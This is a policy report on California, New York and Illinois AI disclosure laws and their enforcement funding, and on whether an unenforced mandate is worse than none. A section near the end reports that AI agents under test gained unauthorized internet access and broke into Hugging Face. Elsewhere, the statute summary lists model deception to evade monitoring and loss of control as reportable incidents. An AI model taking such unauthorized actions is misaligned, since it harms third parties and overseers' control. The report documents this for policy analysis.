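# AI disclosure laws that no agency is funded to enforce: desuetude, selective enforcement and credibility

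## AI disclosure laws and who is paid to enforce them

An AI disclosure law requires the companies that build the most capable AI systems to publish or report how they test those systems for dangerous abilities, what they do with the results, and what went wrong once the systems were in use. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

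A legislature can write a duty to report at very little cost, but checking the reports requires lawyers, analysts and people who understand the technology every year. A legislature can therefore pass a disclosure mandate (a legal duty to publish or report information) without funding its enforcement, and the mandate then stays in force though nobody enforces it. Here, such a law is called an "unenforced mandate". The more familiar term "unfunded mandate" means something else in American politics, a task that one level of government hands to another without paying for it.

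Opinions differ on whether a disclosure law is useful if no agency is funded to enforce it. Some hold that it is worse than no law, because each unpunished breach gives companies less reason to believe that this law, and perhaps the legislature's other laws, will be enforced. This loss is known as a credibility cost. Others think the law still works, because investors, employees and courts read what companies disclose. It can also have an expressive effect, a change in conduct that comes from what the law declares rather than from fear of punishment. A third view is that a law no one uses should lapse. Which AI laws are in this position depends on budgets as well as statutes. This section starts with SB 53 because it is the best documented.

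### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 followed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee them. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, describes the bill as "an extremely light-touch approach". The bill also commits the state to less. Instead of creating a new agency, it gives that role to three existing bodies that already had many other duties: the Department of Justice under the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, and the Department of Technology.

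After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a method they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, explains that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting may leave the public exposed, and that companies hold most of the technical knowledge. So the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it relies on public bodies to check their claims. Because of this reliance, the staffing of those bodies matters more than it would under a law with detailed technical rules.

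The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The disclosures mostly concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer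 or user.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only in-house. The company decides what to promise on each topic, and the law sets no safety standard that the framework must meet. But once the company has published the framework, failing to comply with it violates state law. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

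Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, or earlier. A smaller company's report can be a page listing the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, the restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

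Other disclosures go to the state rather than the public. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, as well as theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be OES. Large developers also send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give OES in writing.

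Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue line, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Late changes to the bill, listed in a California Assembly analysis, lowered that maximum from $10 million. The same changes took the assessments of internal use out of public view and required the summaries to be sent to OES in confidence.

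The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, a limit that summaries of the law tend to omit. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above the computing threshold must produce transparency reports and incident reports, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the chapter sets no civil penalty if it breaches these duties. Hiring more enforcement staff would therefore not allow California to penalize such companies under SB 53.

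### From a breach to a penalty

Before a company pays a penalty for breaking a disclosure law, someone has to detect the breach, someone has to investigate it, a body with legal standing has to bring a case, and a court has to impose the penalty. These jobs call for different people, and enforcement can fail at any of them.

Some violations can be detected without paying an enforcer. Anyone with a web browser can see that a company released a model without a transparency report, and reporters and academics look for such omissions. It is much harder to see whether a company follows its own framework. If a company publishes a promise to test every model for help with bioweapons, outsiders still can't tell whether it ran the tests, or ran them properly. Failures to report incidents are even harder to detect, because a company that hid an incident looks the same from the outside as one that had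 none.

SB 53's confidential reports depend more on paid staff than its public disclosures do. The law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from California's public records law because they might help an attacker. OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, and may review those from members of the public. If it has no staff to do so, the reports go unread, and newspapers and universities cannot read them instead.

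Employees can make up for some of this. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may award attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. These suits don't need much public money because the employee brings them, but someone in the attorney general's office still has to follow up the original report.

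The expense begins with investigation. SB 53 creates no power to inspect a developer's records or systems, so an investigator must rely on the general powers of the attorney general's office and then interpret whatever material they obtain. When the California Legislature was considering the bill, the state Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight people, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. Without them, tips and suspicious gaps in published reports go uninvestigated.

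Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, so no other agency, city prosecutor or injured person can step in if the attorney general's lawyers are busy. The same department's request for a team on illegal online gambling gives a rough idea of how many cases those lawyers could handle. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the department wanted $1.1 million a year for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and consultants. It expected that team to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. On that scale, the eight SB 53 posts might sustain two to five cases at once, and probably fewer, because some of the eight are not lawyers and the team has other duties. A suit against a frontier developer, such as the one California brought against OpenAI in November 2026, could occupy a good part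 of such a team.

The sanction costs the state least, because courts exist anyway. It is also the step that an understaffed agency never reaches.

### Three ways for a mandate to go unenforced

The phrase "has no enforcement" covers at least three legal situations, which differ in how a company would find out about them and how quickly they can change.

Some AI disclosure laws name no enforcer. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, but it has no enforcement clause, so it puts no agency in charge and sets no fine. A developer's lawyer can see this by reading the statute, and only another statute will change it. The attorney general might still be able to act under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, because a breach of AB 2013 could count as an unlawful practice.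 But AB 2013 itself does not assign anyone at the Department of Justice to enforce it.

Other laws name an agency that has no money to enforce them. The lack of funding doesn't appear in the statute, so a company has to look for it in budget documents. A legislature that gives a regulator nothing one year may give it several million dollars the next, and the agency can then investigate conduct from before it was funded, subject to the ordinary time limits on lawsuits. A company that ignores the law while the agency is unfunded therefore risks enforcement later.

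Under the remaining condition, an agency has the power and staff to act, but someone above it tells it not to. A legislature can do this with a spending rider, a clause in a budget law that forbids an agency to spend money on a stated task. A president, governor or minister can do it by instruction. A grace period is a milder version with an end date. South Korea's AI Basic Act came with one, during which the government holds off on fines. Companies there know that the restraint is temporary and can use the time to prepare. Under a rider, companies can't be sure how long the restraint will last, because legislators may drop or renew it in the next budget.

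A law has a funded regulator only where none of the three applies. In this report, a funded regulator is a public body with the legal power to enforce the law and the staff and money to use that power.

A few older legal ideas bear on these conditions. Desuetude is the doctrine that a law lapses, or can no longer support a punishment, after long disuse. No AI disclosure law is nearly old enough for this, as SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, but the doctrine matters to anyone who thinks such laws should be allowed to lapse. Selective enforcement means using a law against some violators but not others. Every agency with limited staff does this, and it is unlawful only when the choice rests on a forbidden ground, such as a defendant's race or religion. A symbolic law is one that a legislature passes to declare a value or reassure the public, with little provision for enforcement.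 Budgets are one of the few hard tests of whether a law is symbolic, because they show how much the legislature was willing to spend on it after it was signed.

### What California pays

By that test SB 53 is more than symbolic, though the money came late. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, about three months into the state's July-to-June financial year, and its duties took effect on January 1, 2026. California's Department of Justice had told legislators to expect costs of about $1.1 million for the rest of that financial year and $2 million a year afterwards. According to the Legislature's analysis, the department also said it could not absorb the cost and could implement the bill "only with an appropriation of additional funding".

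SB 53 could have addressed this warning in its disclosure duties, as it does in its section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. That section becomes operative only once the legislature appropriates money for the cluster. The disclosure duties have no such condition, so they bound developers from the first day, whether or not the state had hired anyone to receive the disclosures.

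The governor asked for that staff in his 2026–27 budget proposal. He proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million in later years, and two positions and $618,000 for OES. Legislators normally see an estimate of what a bill will cost each agency before they vote. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review noted in March 2026 that, because of late amendments, the analysis of SB 53 had left out the cost to OES. The Department of Justice's estimate of eight staff had included setting up a reporting system and reviewing incident reports, both jobs that the final law gave to OES. The department kept its eight positions, so its lawyers may have a little more time for investigations than the estimate assumed.

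Legislative leaders and the governor announced a budget agreement on June 26, 2026, and on SB 53 the governor got what he had asked for. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) gives these figures for California's AI disclosure laws:

| Law | Body | Main work | Posts | Money, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Department of Justice | Investigations, lawsuits, yearly report on whistleblower complaints | 8 | $2.2 million |
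| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Reporting portal, review of incidents, yearly report | 2 | $618,000 |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly advice on whom the law should cover | 1 | $360,000 for temporary help and consultants, plus the post |
| AB 853 | Department of Justice | Enforcement | 4, in the governor's proposal | $1.2 million |

In total, SB 53 gets eleven positions and a little over $3 million a year. The Department of Justice had about 6,100 positions in the governor's budget and OES about 1,900, so the new posts are a tiny share of both. The June agreement also gave OES $668,000 to help cities and counties include household pets in their evacuation plans, $50,000 more than it gave the office to receive reports of AI catastrophes. The funding may still be enough, since the law applies to few companies and two capable people can read many incident reports. They would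 struggle if several serious incidents came in at once, or if the reports were technical enough to need a second opinion. OES has at least begun to attract people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* and has since moved there.

All three offices will soon face their first test. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must advise on whether the law's definitions still fit the industry. From the same date, OES must produce an annual anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

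It is less clear what paid for work on SB 53 from January to June 2026. All of the SB 53 money in the June agreement starts in 2026–27, and the Department of Justice had said that it could not act without extra funds. Cal OES had its reporting portal running by May 2026. The web page that hosts the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, belongs to a Cal OES unit that existed before the law, so the office presumably built the portal with existing staff and money. Investigations need more staff than a portal that receives reports, and probably no one at the Department of Justice was funded to work on SB 53 during those months.

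AB 853 has a different weakness, which is that the governor wanted to pay for its enforcement from a shrinking fund. The bill extends the California AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people recognize AI-generated content. The money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties and settlements from consumer protection suits and which the attorney general can spend on further suits. The state's General Fund, the main account for public spending, borrowed $130 million from it in 2024–25 and another $150 million in 2025–26. The loans have no mandatory repayment date, although the state has scheduled repayment for around 2027–28. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review put the fund's balance at $216 million at the end of 2024–25, $39 million a year later, and $1.9 million at the end of 2026–27.

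Under the June agreement, the same account also provides about $1.8 million in 2026–27 for other new work by the gambling team and on a social media warning label law and one smaller statute. Adding AB 853 would bring the total to about $3 million, more than the account's whole projected balance. New penalties and repayment of the loans may refill the account, but an enforcement budget that depends on winning cases is weakest when a law is new and the agency has not yet brought any. A fee on the regulated companies would avoid this problem but create others. SB 53's money comes from the General Fund, so it doesn't depend on winning cases, but it has to be approved in every annual budget, and the state still expects a deficit of $8.4 billion in 2029–30.

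### New York, Illinois and Washington

Other legislatures have copied California's duties more closely than its arrangements for enforcing them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was tougher when the legislature passed it, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law, and *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found only minor, if meaningful, differences between the two. One difference is in enforcement, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the New York law as combining incident reports with an oversight office. California considered a dedicated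 body in SB 1047 but gave it up. An office that works mainly on frontier AI has less reason to put the subject behind wildfires or consumer fraud, provided that the state funds its staff, and the act that creates the office does not settle how many staff it will have.

Illinois, by contrast, requires private audits. Under the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, large developers must publish frameworks much like California's and have an independent third party check each year whether they comply with their own commitments. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Audits address the hardest part of detection, which outsiders can't do by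 looking at company websites, and assign it to private auditors instead of state employees. Enforcement still depends on a public lawyer acting when an auditor reports that a company broke its commitments.

It is too early to say whether Illinois will enforce its law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, starting with a disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers, and the duties on frameworks and audits follow a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state has until then to find money for enforcement, which is more time than California gave itself.

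The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and approves of their common approach. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. But mandated transparency can do this only if someone enforces it, because a framework that a company writes for itself remains a voluntary promise until a public body is able to sue over it.

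There is no equivalent federal duty to enforce. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress had stalled on AI regulation while the states went ahead. A discussion draft from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a section on transparency in frontier AI and provisions on independent verification, whistleblowers and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October, Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed her own framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on that framework for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the state laws with a single national rule.

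Replacing state disclosure laws with a federal one could weaken enforcement, a risk that the debate over a "patchwork" of state laws tends to miss. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and SB 53 gives way by its own terms wherever federal law preempts it. If Congress passed a national disclosure duty that overrode state laws but gave the responsible agency no staff, California's eleven posts would have little left to enforce. An unenforced national mandate would then have replaced a thinly funded state one. The proposals don't make this inevitable, but funding for enforcement deserves as much attention as the preemption clause.

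### Which laws lack a funded regulator

The European Union and South Korea both name authorities to enforce their AI laws, whereas California's AB 2013 names none. The EU's AI Act assigns supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and leaves most other AI systems to authorities in each member state. But naming an authority does not ensure that it is funded, as California's first six months show. South Korea's grace period limits fines for a time but does not indicate whether its regulators have enough staff.

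Among the American laws, AB 2013 comes closest to having no funded regulator at all. It can be enforced only through a general statute, and any case would compete with everything else the attorney general might do under that statute. SB 53's duties on companies below the $500 million threshold come next. A funded office receives those companies' incident reports, but the act provides no penalty for the attorney general to seek if they send none.

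SB 53 has nominally had a funded regulator for large developers since July 2026. It is fair to call the funding thin, since it is enough for a few investigations and perhaps a few lawsuits, with two people to read confidential incident reports for a state of nearly 40 million. AB 853 is also thinly funded, and its funding is less secure if it comes from a fund that the state has largely emptied. New York has provided for an office, whose strength will depend on its budget. In Illinois, the duties have not begun.

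From January to June 2026, SB 53 was the closest any frontier safety law has come to having no funded enforcer. But the act requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted text for five years, so an investigator hired in the second half of 2026 can still ask to see what a company left out in the first half.

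## The case that an unenforceable mandate is worse than none

On one view, Californians would have been better off without SB 53 in the first half of 2026, when the state probably had no lawyer funded to enforce it. A law with no effect makes people no worse off, so anyone who calls an unenforced law worse than none has to point to harm that the law itself causes.

An unenforceable mandate could be worse than none in three ways. The public may hear that the legislature has dealt with a danger and stop asking for more. Unpunished breaches may damage the legislature's credibility, as companies learn that its threats are empty. And officials gain a power that nobody expects them to use, which lets them use it at will against a company that has annoyed them but not against its rivals.

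### Reassurance

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of how laws reassure the public in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). American statutes regulating business, such as the antitrust laws, often promised far more than regulators delivered, yet the public seldom protested. Edelman argued that different groups want different things from a law. Regulated companies are organized and have money at stake, so they follow the details and bargain for tangible benefits. Most other people know little about the details and mainly receive the assurance that somebody is in charge. Once reassured, they stop pressing for action, and the companies can bargain with the regulator without public scrutiny.

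If Edelman is right, the law causes public pressure to fade when it would otherwise have continued. That is hard to prove, because people also lose interest in dangers that no legislature has acted on.

The Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert studied a law that fits Edelman's description well, a temporary act Norway passed in December 1948 to limit housemaids' hours and regulate their overtime. The act carried penalties, but in practice a maid who wanted it enforced had to complain about the family she worked for. Aubert and two colleagues, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri, interviewed 218 housewives who employed maids and 221 maids, and published the results in 1952. They asked what people knew about the act and what working conditions were like in the household. Neither group knew the rules well. Many households were breaking them, and there was little sign that households that knew the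 rules followed them any better. Where conditions did match the act, custom and the demand for maids explained this better than the act did.

In a later essay, *Some Social Functions of Legislation* (1966), Aubert asked why parliament had passed such a law. He noticed that its supporters described it both as a codification of what decent households already did, which made enforcement seem unnecessary, and as an important reform for a neglected group of workers. The two descriptions don't fit together easily, but they allowed politicians who wanted labor reform and politicians who wanted to keep the state out of private homes to vote for the same text.

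Both descriptions appear in the case for SB 53. A press release from its author, then state senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill as codifying safety commitments that the companies had already made voluntarily, and also as a way to "ensure greater accountability across the industry". The two descriptions are compatible as long as the state can sue over a broken promise, but when it can't, SB 53 comes close to the housemaid law.

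The legal scholar John Dwyer described a different kind of symbolic law in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to limit hazardous air pollutants to levels that left "an ample margin of safety". Some of these pollutants cause cancer and have no known safe dose, so a literal reading would have meant closing whole industries. The agency was unwilling to do that but could not openly refuse, so it stalled, setting standards for only a handful of substances in twenty years. Meanwhile, members of Congress took credit for voting for public health and left the agency to take the blame. Congress replaced the scheme in 1990 with a workable one that named 189 pollutants, so the public's reassurance did eventually wear off, but only after two decades.

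### What companies learn from an unpunished breach

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight conditions that a system of rules must meet to count as law, including that the rules be public, clear and possible to obey. The last condition is congruence, meaning that what officials do must match the rules they have declared. Fuller based this on reciprocity. A government asks people to follow its rules and in return assures them that these are the rules it will apply. He was thinking mainly of officials who mistreat citizens, but he counted indifference among the causes of incongruence, and the argument extends to laws that officials ignore. If one company pays for safety tests and reports an embarrassing incident, its rival does neither, and the state treats them alike, then the state has broken its assurance to the company that complied.

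Fuller's argument explains why non-enforcement is unfair to the companies that comply. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) provides the most useful account of how non-enforcement changes behavior. Its formal model starts from the fact that authorities can rarely watch everyone and so rely on private people to report violations. Louis XIII outlawed dueling in France in 1626, but French officers fought some 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of his successor's reign, because the authorities seldom saw the duels and the witnesses approved of them.

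In the model, each person or firm chooses how far to go in some harmful behavior, such as tax evasion, and the law sets an upper limit. Each is then paired with a random partner, and both lose if their behavior differs, as when an honest business has to deal with one that wants everything paid in cash. The authorities detect a violation themselves with probability η. If they miss it, a law-abiding partner has a reason to report the violator, because the authorities will then force the violator back to the legal limit and so bring the partners' behavior closer together. The violator also pays a fine, φ. A partner who is also breaking the law stays silent, since an investigator would find both violations.

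Suppose that a share *s* of firms obey the law, and that all of them report any violator they meet. A violator's expected fine is then

φ × [η + (1 − η) × *s*]

If the authorities detect 5 percent of violations themselves and rely on law-abiding firms to report the rest, a violator faces a 90.5 percent chance of a fine when nine firms in ten obey the law. When only three in ten obey it, the chance falls to 33.5 percent, although the authorities are working just as hard. Firms that expect fewer reports have more reason to break the law, which reduces reports further. The same statute and fine can therefore result in widespread obedience or widespread violation, depending on what firms expect of one another. In a version of the model that runs over several generations, each generation takes its norms from the previous one, so widespread violation at the start can persist.

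Acemoglu and Jackson assume that a report always leads to enforcement. An unenforced mandate removes that assumption, and it is easy to change the formula to allow for this. Let *r* be the probability that anyone acts on a report:

φ × [η + (1 − η) × *s* × *r*]

When no agency is funded to enforce a law, η and *r* are both close to zero, and so is the expected fine. This holds even if every other company obeys and every worried employee writes to the attorney general, because private reports can make a public office more effective but can't replace it.

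An unenforced disclosure law would lose credibility roughly as follows. A company leaves a required test result out of a report, and nothing happens. Its staff and competitors notice, and the competitors wonder why they are paying for the same test. An engineer who might have told the attorney general decides that it isn't worth the risk to her career. A year later the legislature funds enforcement, but by then some of the people best placed to report violations have approved incomplete reports themselves and have a reason to keep quiet, which makes the lapse in enforcement hard to reverse.

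The model gives good reason to fear an unenforced law that demands a lot, but it doesn't show that an undemanding one is worse than none. In the model, widespread violation occurs when a law is far stricter than existing norms. A loose law does some good. Acemoglu and Jackson find that a loose law on one behavior leads to less violation of a law on another than having no law on the first, because firms that obey both can report a partner for breaking either. SB 53 is loose in this sense, since each company writes its own framework and most of the large ones had already made similar promises.

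### Does contempt for one law spread to others?

Legislators should worry more if contempt for SB 53 makes companies or citizens more willing to ignore laws on privacy or tax. Judges and legal scholars had long assumed that something like this happens. Nadler tested the idea experimentally in *Flouting the Law* (2005) and found no earlier experiments on it.

In her first experiment, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, three of them about laws on the seizure of property, income tax and searches of rented homes. Half the students read versions that made the laws look unjust, and the other half read more favorable versions. A different experimenter then asked them, in what appeared to be a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offenses, such as parking illegally, copying software and taking office supplies home. Students who had read about unjust laws were more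 willing overall to break unrelated ones. The difference was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, and only the software item showed a statistically significant difference on its own.

The other two experiments come closer to non-enforcement, because they concern a wrongdoer who goes unpunished. Participants read about David Cash, a real 18-year-old who walked away while his friend attacked a young girl. The friend then killed her. Some participants read that Cash went to prison for a year, and others that he was not punished. All then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping cart and faced life in prison under a "three strikes" law. The evidence and the judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so a vote to acquit counted as a refusal to follow the law.

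Cash's fate made no overall difference among 228 students. Of those who read that he went free, 43 percent voted to acquit, compared with 41 percent of those who read that he was jailed. Women followed the predicted pattern but men showed the opposite one, which Nadler had not expected and could not fully explain. She repeated the experiment online with 149 adults from the general public. This time men and women behaved alike, and 39 percent voted to acquit when Cash had gone free, compared with 16 percent when he had gone to prison.

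The online experiment also had a group that read nothing about Cash, and 24 percent of them voted to acquit, compared with 39 percent of those who read that he went unpunished. The worse-than-none view depends on this comparison between an unpunished wrong and no case at all. With so few participants, the difference could have been due to chance. However, the two groups did differ significantly when they rated the defendant's guilt on a seven-point scale. So there is some evidence that impunity does harm by itself, but much of the effect on verdicts may come from the good that a deserved punishment does.

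Nadler acknowledges other limits. Her participants spent at most about half an hour on the material, and she did not measure how long the effect lasted. A bad mood might explain part of it. The first experiment recorded only what people said they would do, and the mock jurors who defied the judge were probably acting out of mercy, not self-interest. A follow-up by Mullen and Nadler, *Moral Spillovers*, observed actual conduct instead of stated intentions. Participants who read about a trial whose outcome offended their moral convictions were more likely to keep a borrowed pen than those who approved of the outcome.

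None of these experiments tested a law left unenforced. They used laws that readers thought unjust, or a verdict that outraged them, and a missing transparency report is unlikely to provoke similar anger. The participants were also individuals, whereas a frontier developer relies on lawyers when deciding whether to comply. Those lawyers can check whether California has funded its privacy regulator, so they don't need to infer it from SB 53. Contempt seems more likely to spread among members of the public, who don't read budgets, than among the companies the law is meant to control.

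### The published criticisms of California's laws

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists four things that the act lacks. Without regular verification, enforcement will probably reach only flagrant cases. Without a minimum standard, a company could lawfully publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. No agency can update the act's definitions without new legislation. The act also has no emergency power, so a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

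Even so, ARI calls the act "a good first step for transparency". It objects to Congress copying SB 53 nationwide, because state legislatures can amend their laws every year while Congress may take many years to amend one. A weak federal law could be worse than none if it displaced stronger state laws and then stayed unchanged.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* comes closer to Edelman. It argues that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions without proving that they work, and that such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". It also objects that everything depends on one attorney general with hundreds of other priorities. As evidence that disclosure fails, it cites the 2008 financial crash, which happened despite extensive disclosure rules for banks and listed companies. But the United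 States had a large, funded securities regulator in 2008, so the crash suggests that disclosure can fail even when someone enforces it. That is a reason to doubt disclosure laws in general, whether or not they are funded. Despite its objections, the essay ends by calling SB 53 a start.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for harm in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They study laws on training data, including California's AB 2013, and describe three fallacies. Legislators require disclosures too vague for the stated purpose, assume that companies will comply without an enforcer, and assume that published information will change what developers and the public do. A novelist, for instance, can't learn from a summary of data sources whether a company trained its model on her book. The paper draws its warning about enforcement from American food labels. The Food and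 Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet federal agencies stopped checking labels by random sampling.

Shen and colleagues also show how AB 2013 can penalize honesty. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives the books' authors material for a potentially expensive lawsuit. A developer that publishes nothing risks only an unlikely case under the Unfair Competition Law, where the civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Both companies could have kept quiet without AB 2013, so the law exposes the company that obeys it to a legal risk that its less scrupulous rival avoids. Better enforcement would remove much of that rival's advantage, so this harm comes specifically from leaving the mandate unenforced.

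SB 53 may mislead employees in a similar way. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited the act's protection to employees in critical safety roles and left out contractors. Someone who has heard only that California protects AI whistleblowers may come forward, lose her job and then discover that the act doesn't apply to her. California's general whistleblower statute reduces this risk for employees, though not for contractors, because it protects any employee who reports a breach of state law to the government. SB 53 widens that protection by making illegal some conduct that was previously only alarming.

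### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, apparently to obtain information about the test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an OES official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

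In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reports that Wiener and several AI safety experts now see the defeat of SB 1047, his earlier and tougher bill, as a mistake. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI claims only that the state could by now have begun to set up mandatory audits. Outsiders know about the attack from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit, who agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

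Wiener regrets losing SB 1047, but he has not suggested that California would be better off without SB 53, and the attack would not support that conclusion. OES had no report to act on because the legislature had drawn the reporting duty narrowly. More staff would not have changed this.

SB 53 did not quiet the public argument in the aftermath, although Governor Newsom's office pointed to it when criticized. A spokesperson told Mission Local that its question ignored the governor's signing of the law, a response that fits Edelman's account of statutes as reassurance. Legislators still held their hearing, the attorney general announced an investigation, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen the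 law, which it had once opposed. A spectacular incident is an easy test, however, because reassurance would do most of its damage in years when nothing dramatic happens. Illinois is better evidence that a weak law need not end the debate, since its governor signed a law with mandatory audits in early July, nine months after California enacted its weaker one.

### Whether California could have had a stronger law

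California lost something by passing a law as weak as SB 53 if the alternative was a better law, but if the alternative was no law, the critics have to show that having none would have been preferable.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* denies that a stronger law would have been better. The libertarian think tank accepts the reasoning behind "trust but verify", which is that nobody yet agrees on what counts as dangerous behavior in an AI model, so legislators should collect facts before they write detailed rules. But it worries that reporting will become "a mere administrative formality", with companies filing summaries every quarter even when nothing has changed. It expects legislators would then turn to stricter measures, whereas Edelman would expect the formality to satisfy everyone.

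The foundation also says the filings' value depends on whether OES analyzes them and shares what it learns. Its argument is therefore a good defense of a narrow law with a funded office to administer it, but not of an unenforced mandate.

The legislature was willing to go further than SB 53. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, although 165 companies and organizations registered opposition and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom against it. Newsom vetoed the bill. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he objected in his veto message that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings.

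SB 53 was much stronger in July 2025 than when the governor signed it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) describes what two rounds of amendments removed, on August 29 and September 5. The July version required independent audits, and it required companies to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had yet been hurt. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told a hearing that the attorney general would also lose the authority to issue regulations under the act. His communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but his staff would not say who had asked for which cut.

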